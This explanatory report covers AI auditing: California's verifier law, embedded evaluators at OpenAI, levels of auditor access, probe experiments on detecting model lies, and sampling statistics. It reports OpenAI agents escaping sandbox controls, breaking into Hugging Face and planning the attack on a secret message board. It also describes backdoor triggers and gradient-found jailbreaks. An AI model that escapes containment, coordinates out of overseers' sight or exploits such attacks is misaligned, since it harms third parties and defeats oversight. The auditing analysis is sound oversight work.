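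SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations, which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. They must report each year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. If somebody sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit by one of these organisations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's summary takes this to mean that an audit might count in the company's favour, though the exact meaning is unclear.

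On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq's summary instead applies both dates to the registry. In the order, Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should go further.

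### The dispute over licensed verifiers

The AI governance nonprofit Fathom wants verification organisations to compete with each other. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government can't keep pace with the technology and that companies can't be trusted to assess themselves. Under its proposal, the government would decide which outcomes AI companies must achieve and license expert organisations to check whether they do. Companies that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political choices.

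Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which private verifiers could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. Fathom's version leaves out this power, so a verifier's main sanction is to refuse certification, which risks losing the client.

Competition could encourage verifiers to develop better tests, but Scholl thinks they would compete on speed and price. One licensed verifier might take six weeks and charge $200,000, while another takes two weeks and charges $50,000. If both certificates bring the same legal protection, most companies will choose the cheaper one. The old Gujarat market supports Scholl's view, since competition there pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly.

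The threat of losing a licence should discourage careless work, but only if the state discovers the carelessness in time. Scholl points out that the rating agencies' penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival. The state could re-examine a sample of hiring-tool audits within months and find out which verifiers had been lenient. Verifiers who judge the risk of a rare catastrophe would be much harder to check, because a careless verifier and a careful one may both go years without approving a system that causes one.

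Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve. Verifiers would no longer compete for clients, but the auditors in Gujarat still competed for the accuracy bonus after the researchers assigned them to plants. A state could offer a similar bonus wherever it can measure accuracy.

California's experts, who included Hadfield, proposed a mix of these ideas in November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced their recommendation that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also recommended that the state license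 verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

The report covers only catastrophic risks, not discrimination by hiring tools or benefit systems. It argues that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to check for other harms.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. He says this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

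### Embedded evaluators

The executive order also raised the question of whether leading AI companies should have to host verifiers in their labs. An embedded evaluator works inside the company being audited for weeks or months, with access to people and systems that outsiders rarely see. In exchange, she usually accepts the company's conditions on what she may publish.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

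The blogger thezvi sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

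For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo couldn't publish it. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a claim and explain how this limited its conclusions. That would give OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, though readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

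Several AI safety researchers think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This could discourage the employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

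Evaluators also depend on companies for future access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

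Some reformers want to stop companies from paying their auditors directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have.

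Paying evaluators from a common pool would make them less dependent on any one company's money, but they would still need each company's permission to enter. The auditors in Gujarat didn't have this problem, because the law required plants to be audited and the board could close those that refused. Evaluators of AI labs or hiring tools would need a similar legal right of access before they could criticise a company without worrying that it wouldn't let them back in.

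## Deciding how much access the audit needs

A legal right of access would have to specify what an auditor may see, and that should depend on the claim she is checking. She may need only a hiring tool's decisions to find out whether it passes men and women at equal rates, but to find out why it passes fewer women, she will usually have to examine the tool itself or how its makers trained it.

### What each kind of access adds

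Suppose the hiring tool is a small neural network, a model that turns an application into a list of numbers and passes them through several layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a score, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 60 or more.

An auditor who sees only the tool's outputs, here a yes or a no, can compare results across groups and submit applications that differ only in the name. She can also search for applications that make the tool fail, but she has to guess where to look.

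An auditor who can see the scores can detect effects too small to change a particular decision. The tool might score the same résumé 72 under the name Emily and 64 under the name Lakisha. Both get interviews, but with a slightly weaker résumé, the same eight-point difference could mean that only Emily does.

Internal activations are the numbers that a model's layers produce while it processes an application. An auditor can train a second, simpler model to predict the applicant's sex from them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test for a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a second model can't predict from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot doesn't treat the two differently. A successful prediction is weaker evidence that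 it does, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how much the score would change if she altered each part of the application slightly. She can follow the gradients to search for failures much faster than by guessing. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back. But if she holds the weights themselves, she can also copy the model.

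Some questions concern things outside the model. Casper and colleagues call access to training data, code, documents and the company's own test results "outside-the-box" access. An auditor could have learned from one line of documentation that the hospital risk score predicted spending, but not from a list of the model's weights. The company's test results also let the auditor concentrate on whatever the company didn't test.

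Logs record what the system did in real cases. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, lists the records that a business using someone else's model is likely to hold. They include the instructions in force at the time and the documents and tools the model used. Staff can explain what a log entry means, or why the company abandoned an earlier version of the system.

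The usual labels for access can cause confusion. *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" access to mean logs and instructions without any of the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean limited access to those internals, along with the ability to fine-tune. A company could therefore promise grey-box access and provide only logs and instructions to an auditor who expected to examine the internals and fine-tune the model. An access agreement should instead list what the auditor will be able to see and do, and the auditor should publish that list with her findings. Casper and colleagues also think that readers need to know what access an auditor had before they can interpret her results.

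### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. As far as they could tell, all outside audits of the leading AI models had been black-box audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations.

Their main argument is that an auditor who tests only the inputs she thinks of is likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted during training. For example, a lender's model might approve anyone whose form contained a particular misspelt street name, and ten thousand ordinary test applications would probably never reveal the trigger.

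Gradients make unusual failures easier to find. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading language models of the time, by using gradients to attack an openly available model and then trying the same text on the closed ones. Some of these attacks look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. White-box methods don't guarantee success, though, and Casper and colleagues describe some of the more promising ones as active research.

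A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if someone later removes the filter. And if she asks a language model why it made a decision, its explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision.

Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is a serious problem for a claim such as "the model never helps anyone build a weapon". But many claims about automated decisions concern rates, which an auditor can estimate from a random sample regardless of how the tool works, as long as she is testing the real tool.

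*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and defends its advantages. The auditor gets evidence about the particular system, can test cases that haven't come up yet, and can use the same method whatever kind of model is inside. She can also submit the same query to software a thousand times, which would be hard to do with a loan officer. But a company that recognises the auditor's queries could answer them differently, so Cen and Alur go too far when they add that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

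Both sides of this debate have interests in it. Three of the Casper paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access. Google, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point, because source code often doesn't show how a system will behave, but this is no reason to withhold activations or training data.

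### Trade secrets, personal data and copying

Companies worry that an auditor could leak their methods to a competitor or copy a model that was expensive to build. A leaked model could also harm the public if criminals used it. Training data and logs may contain personal details about people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Some organisations also want to keep their scoring rules secret so that nobody can game them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats the risk of gaming as the main reason for secrecy when a public agency uses AI to score grant applications.

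Restricting auditors to queries doesn't remove these risks. The same paper cites research showing that outsiders can extract weights and training data from models already in use. The question is therefore how much risk deeper access adds and whether a company can control it.

One way to control access is to let the auditor analyze the model without giving her a copy. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, runs the calculations she requests and sends her the results. In one proposed version, she develops her tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real ones.

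Having the company run the auditor's program could also protect personal data. The auditor could write a program that counts rejected applicants by sex and age, test it on invented records, and receive only the totals from the real ones. The company would still have to withhold very small totals, since "one rejected woman over 60" may identify somebody. The auditor would also be relying on the company to use the right data.

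It can be hard to tell which results are safe to release. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but someone could reconstruct the model from certain products of weights and activations. They suggest that companies should be able to object to individual requests and have someone adjudicate the dispute. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to build a query system that is secure but flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

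The auditor can also work in a secure room on the company's premises, using the company's machines. This costs more than remote access, but the auditor can work more freely. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person, so governments already accept similar arrangements for very sensitive sites.

Confidentiality terms can support either arrangement. Financial auditors already sign non-disclosure clauses, train their staff to handle clients' information and face penalties for misusing it. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because competitors regularly try to hire them. They are less sure that a company could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as reliably as on employees. Strict terms can also limit what an auditor publishes, as they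 do in the agreements with embedded evaluators.

Safeguards such as a secure room can keep a model from leaking, but they don't help when a company refuses access because it fears what the auditor may find. Casper and colleagues note that deeper access could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the company to lawsuits. Competition also makes companies more secretive, according to Vadlamani and colleagues.

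### Measuring what access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much an audit improves with deeper access, compared with other things an auditor might ask for. They simulated auditors using small neural networks, which they call probes. Each probe received whatever an auditor could see, and learned to answer the audit question from examples whose answers the researchers already knew.

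The researchers varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it had and how large it was. The probe's size, measured in parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns), represented the auditor's computing power. At the first level of access, the probe received the model's answer. At the second, it received the model's score or, for language models, the probabilities of its words. Each later level added one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

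The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, on invented data about two groups. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. A probe then estimated a classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses.

Goyal and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. For example, an estimate of 0.15 for a true gap of 0.20 is off by 0.05. Access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

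The gap in pass rates between two groups depends only on the model's outputs, so seeing more outputs improves an estimate of it much more than seeing how the model arrived at each one. Suppose a tool passes about half of each group. If an auditor simply counts the results of 50 queries per group, her estimate of the gap has a standard error (roughly the size of a typical miss) of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 queries per group, it falls to 1 point. An auditor who wants only to measure the gap should generally ask for more queries before she asks for the weights.

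The second task was to spot substituted answers, where the company returns the model's response to a different application from the one the auditor submitted. For example, it might hide a rejection by returning the response to a similar application that the model accepts. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers. For each query, they chose a substitute that was as similar as possible but received the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

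They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen substituted response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With only yes-or-no answers, the probes' average AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. An auditor who sees only a "yes" can't tell that it belongs to a different application unless she already knows how the model would treat the one she sent. Adding the score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose.

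These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even a probe with access to every layer would rank roughly three pairs in ten the wrong way round. The average includes probes trained on a single query per model, and probes trained on more did better, up to about 100 queries. Matching the substitutes on confidence also made the task hard. When the researchers ignored confidence and picked the nearest application with the opposite decision, the scores alone allowed nearly perfect detection, because the substitutes all had scores close to the cut-off. An auditor with access to scores would therefore catch a company that ignored confidence when choosing substitutes, but might not catch one that matched it.

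For the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model had been told either to answer honestly or to deceive, and then asked whether a simple statement was true. When one of the models, Llama, was told to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is a city, it replied that Bishkek was "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". The researchers counted a reply as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probes had access to the question and the reply, but not to the instruction to deceive.

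Without access to the model's hidden layers, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, probes reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The results also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, probes reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that set an access rule after testing only Gemma might therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

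The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as denying knowledge of an answer to someone who says he is planning an attack. With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. When models lied by choosing a different answer to a multiple-choice question, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and access to more of the model made them worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise signs of the instruction to lie. An auditor using such a detector on a real system wouldn't know which kind of lie to expect, so she should treat the 0.99 with caution.

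The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and were trained on synthetic data, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial hiring tool. A better detector than these probes might do more with the same access, so Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. The researchers also trained the probes on large numbers of models or replies whose true answers they knew, and few real auditors would have such data.

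The results also contradict Casper and colleagues less than they may seem to. Outputs are best suited to measuring things such as an average over many applicants, while Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare failures and their causes. Goyal and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

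Their most practical suggestion is that auditors and companies could bargain. If a company refuses to reveal its model's hidden layers, the auditor could ask for ten times as many queries instead. That would be a good trade if she is measuring a fairness gap, but a bad one if she suspects the company of substituting answers and sees only yes-or-no outputs.

### OpenAI's terms after the Hugging Face attack

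A company with no legal duty to admit auditors can largely set the terms of their access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Goyal and colleagues note that the attack didn't trigger California's reporting rules for AI developers, which cover only a narrow class of incidents.

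Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation as very limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms all of these terms but makes some of them look more reasonable. Two of the researchers worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice to look at more data. Six of the seven questions closely matched ones METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

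An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, so even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't rerun the model to see what it would do in other situations.

The extra visits gave METR much more evidence. It first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, it received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the secret message board where they planned the attack. To check for gaps, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check whenever two sets of records should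 match, though it is weaker if both sets come from the audited party, as they did here.

METR also needed a lot of computing power, because many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free use of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help read them. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also been about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule this out.

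OpenAI could redact METR's public report, but it could not stop METR from describing the scope and terms of the work. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

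The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had most of the relevant transcripts and talked to nine researchers, but it couldn't run the main model, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It could therefore describe in detail what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but it couldn't explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also outside the investigation's scope.

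One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR was more positive and praised OpenAI for sharing so much so early. Both reactions are understandable, since OpenAI gave more access than it had to but also set the limits.

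### Minimum access for common questions

The table below lists some common audit questions and the least access that could support a useful answer to each. Goyal and colleagues tested versions of only three of these questions (the first, third and sixth), on simplified systems or benchmark data. The other rows are judgments based on the arguments and cases above.

| Audit question | Minimum access | What could still go wrong |
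|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select two groups at different rates? | Outputs for a random sample of real cases, with each person's group | The auditor may not learn why the rates differ |
| Does a name or other single trait change the result? | Outputs for matched applications, preferably with scores | Real applicants may differ from invented ones |
| Is the company returning the model's real answers? | Scores and hidden layers | A careful company may still escape detection |
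| Does the model fail on rare inputs? | Supervised use of the weights | The search may miss some failures |
| What did the developer train the score to predict? | Training documents and data | The documents may be wrong or out of date |
| Is a language model lying? | One hidden layer, and known examples of the same kind of lie | The model may lie in an unfamiliar way |
| What happened in a particular case or incident? | Complete logs, and staff who can explain them | Someone may have lost or altered the records |
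| Why did the model learn to behave this way? | The model itself, its training data and the staff who trained it | The auditor may have to retrain the model without some of the data |

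## Testing a system from outside with queries

An auditor with black-box access has to choose her inputs to suit the question. To find out whether a hiring tool reacts to a woman's name, she should send it pairs of applications that differ only in the name. She can rarely use the same test cases to find out how often the tool rejects qualified people, because that requires something close to a random sample of its real applicants.

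### Four ways to design a test

Researchers who send matched résumés to human employers usually vary details such as the layout, because a recruiter who received two nearly identical résumés might realise she was being tested. Software that scores each application separately does not compare them, so an auditor can send it two versions that are identical except for the name. If the software always gives the same result for the same application, a single pair with different results proves that the name changed that decision.

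She needs more pairs to find out whether the tool tends to favour one sex. Suppose she sends 200 pairs and the two versions get different decisions in 14 of them. The man's version gets the better decision in 12 of those pairs and the woman's in two. If the tool favoured neither sex, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 1.3% of such tests.

Matched pairs can't detect discrimination that works through some other attribute. A tool that penalises career breaks would treat a man and a woman with the same break alike, but could still reject more women because more women take breaks. A name can suggest someone's age or social class as well as their sex.

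Some systems respond to a person's history, which an auditor can imitate with test accounts. She might create two accounts on a job site that differ only in stated sex, have software browse the same pages with each, and compare the ads they receive. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a US court compared this to sending matched testers to a landlord. But a system may treat a week-old account differently from a real user's.

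Volunteers can supply real histories by donating their data, for instance by installing a browser extension that records the ads they see. This shows what the site did to actual people, including things an auditor wouldn't have thought to test. But volunteers choose themselves, and the men and women among them differ in many ways besides gender. If the women see fewer ads for engineering jobs, it may be because they searched for different things.

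To estimate a rate, the auditor can submit a random sample of realistic cases, drawn from sources such as public records or past applicants who agree to take part. If the cases don't resemble the people the system judges, a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias. Like donated data, a random sample can reveal a disparity without showing what caused it.

### The Facebook ad study

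*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) shows how much outsiders can learn from careful comparisons. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad. The researchers wanted to know whether Facebook's choices could favour men or women when the advertiser hadn't asked for either. They couldn't inspect the algorithm, so they spent more than $8,500 running their own ads.

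Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that rival advertisers' bids and the mix of people online would affect every ad alike. Facebook showed the lumber job ads to an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, and the janitor job ads to one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

Facebook reported the sex of the people it reached, but not their race, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They uploaded an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so Facebook's figures on where people lived also showed roughly what race they were.

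One possible explanation was that men and women clicked on different ads and Facebook adjusted who saw each ad in response. The researchers tested this with pictures that were 98% transparent, which looked like white squares to people but could still be read by software. When the ads targeted all US adults, the invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects reached an audience about 60% male, and those with stereotypically female subjects reached one about 45% male. Users couldn't have caused this difference, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures itself.

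Ali and colleagues traced the disparity to Facebook's delivery system, but they couldn't tell how the system worked or which features of the job ads mattered. They also couldn't rule out the defence that Facebook was showing each job to the people best qualified for it, a practice US law may allow.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested the defence that skewed ad delivery reflects differences in qualifications. They advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies with different workforces. For example, delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's are mostly men, while those for the grocery service Instacart are mostly women. Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by sex in a way that qualifications couldn't explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

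That still left at least two explanations for Facebook's skew. The company might have trained its algorithm on biased data, or the algorithm might have been optimizing for clicks. Facebook's owner, Meta, later reached a settlement with the US government over ad delivery, but an engineer who wanted to fix the problem would have needed to know which explanation was right. Imana and colleagues note that earlier studies of Google's ads could establish even less. One found that accounts set to female saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs, but it couldn't separate the effect of Google's algorithm from that of competition among advertisers.

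### Legal and contractual barriers

Anyone can test Facebook's ad system by buying ads, but most automated decisions are harder for outsiders to test. An auditor can't send a thousand résumés to an employer's private screening tool without submitting a thousand job applications, and making false claims to test a benefits agency's system could be fraud.

Even when a website lets anyone sign up, its terms often forbid fake accounts. In 2016, four academics, including Christian Sandvig and Alan Mislove, who also worked on the Facebook study, sued the US government because they feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a site's terms isn't enough for a criminal charge. The court then dismissed the suit as moot, but Technology & Marketing Law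 Blog's *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020) counts the ruling as a win for the researchers.

The DC court's decision was a limited win for people who scrape websites. The law firm ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that the decision doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia, and the consultancy DisputeSoft notes that website owners can still sue people who break their terms.

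More recently, platforms have turned to copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. McCarthy (2026), in *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention*, describes how platforms now argue that this section covers their defences against bots, even on pages anyone can read. Courts haven't settled the question. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed Google's claim against SerpApi, a company that sells scraped data. But Weld (2026), in *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, reports that in July 2026 a Manhattan judge let most of Reddit's scraping suit against the same company proceed. Neither case involves an audit, but a broad win for the platforms could expose auditors who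 use the same techniques to similar claims.

A company can also deter auditors without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) suggests that the risk of losing an account may dissuade many researchers from testing AI models at all, because they need their accounts for other work. AI developers often claim to support independent research without stating clearly which tests they allow.

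The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Researchers seeking public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, according to European Commission guidance (2025). Those who pass a further vetting process can request data that isn't public. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) describes a May 2026 meeting to help launch the first such requests.

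Platforms have resisted giving researchers access to data. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting such access. This was the first fine under the act (Batt and Dinçer, 2026, *December 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). The news site Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission objected to X's ban on scraping, among other things. X later agreed to state that its terms don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data, but a later Tech Policy Press analysis warns that this doesn't give researchers a positive right to scrape, and that X might still block them by technical means. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were giving researchers too little access (Bellissens, 2025, *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta and TikTok are failing*).

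These rights cover research into systemic risks on very large platforms. They wouldn't help an auditor test an employer's screening tool or a benefits agency's fraud detector.

### How many queries a gap needs

Even an auditor with permission may have to pay for each query or stay within a limit. If she sends too few queries, she can't tell a real gap from chance.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The standard error of the gap is

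√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the gap is 10 points, give or take about 14. The tool might favour men by 24 points or women by 4, and the test can't exclude equality. The impact ratio is 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.59 to 1.09.

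The auditor should therefore work out the sample size before she starts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 40%, she needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.10²

or about 385 people in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap of 5 points would need about four times as many people, or roughly 1,560 per group.

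An auditor who makes many comparisons can also find differences that are due to chance. If she compares 20 pairs of groups that the tool treats identically, she can expect about one false alarm at the 5% level. Ali and colleagues compared each of their eleven jobs with every other, which made 55 comparisons, so they divided their 1% significance threshold by 55. Most of the differences were still statistically significant.

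### When no failures turn up

An auditor may be looking for a failure that should never happen, such as a benefits system stopping payments to someone whose file shows she is eligible. Suppose the auditor submits 3,000 independent, randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the 3,000th power, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. When no failures are found, dividing 3 by the number of queries gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

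This is the same reasoning as in the accountant's sample of 60 ledger entries, and the bound could still allow a lot of harm. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million decisions. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million queries without a failure.

The queries must also be independent. If an auditor produces 3,000 cases by putting 100 names into each of 30 templates, and failures depend only on the template, she has effectively run 30 tests. Her bound on the failure rate is then close to 10%.

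Even a proper random sample can miss a rare group. Suppose the system always rejects people with a particular foreign document, and one claimant in 10,000 has it. A sample of 3,000 claimants has a 74% chance of including nobody with that document. The auditor could then truthfully report an overall failure rate below 0.1%, although the rate for those people was 100%.

The bound is even less useful against someone who is trying to make the system fail. A phrase that guarantees any résumé a high score, like a backdoor, will probably never turn up in a random sample. But once the phrase appears on a job seekers' forum, hundreds of applicants may use it. To find such weaknesses, the auditor has to search for them as a cheat would. If she finds none, she can't estimate a failure rate from that, because the inputs she tried don't represent any real population.

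### Stopping early and choosing queries

Sometimes a gap is obvious long before the auditor reaches her planned sample size. But she shouldn't run an ordinary test after every batch and stop at the first significant result, because each extra test raises the overall risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, that risk rises to about 14%.

Sequential tests let an auditor check the results repeatedly as they come in, because their stopping rules account for the repeated checks. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each query that the system treats two groups differently. The odds are set so that she can't expect to gain if it treats them equally. In that case, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. She can therefore stop and report a disparity when she reaches $20, with no more than a 5% risk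 of a false alarm.

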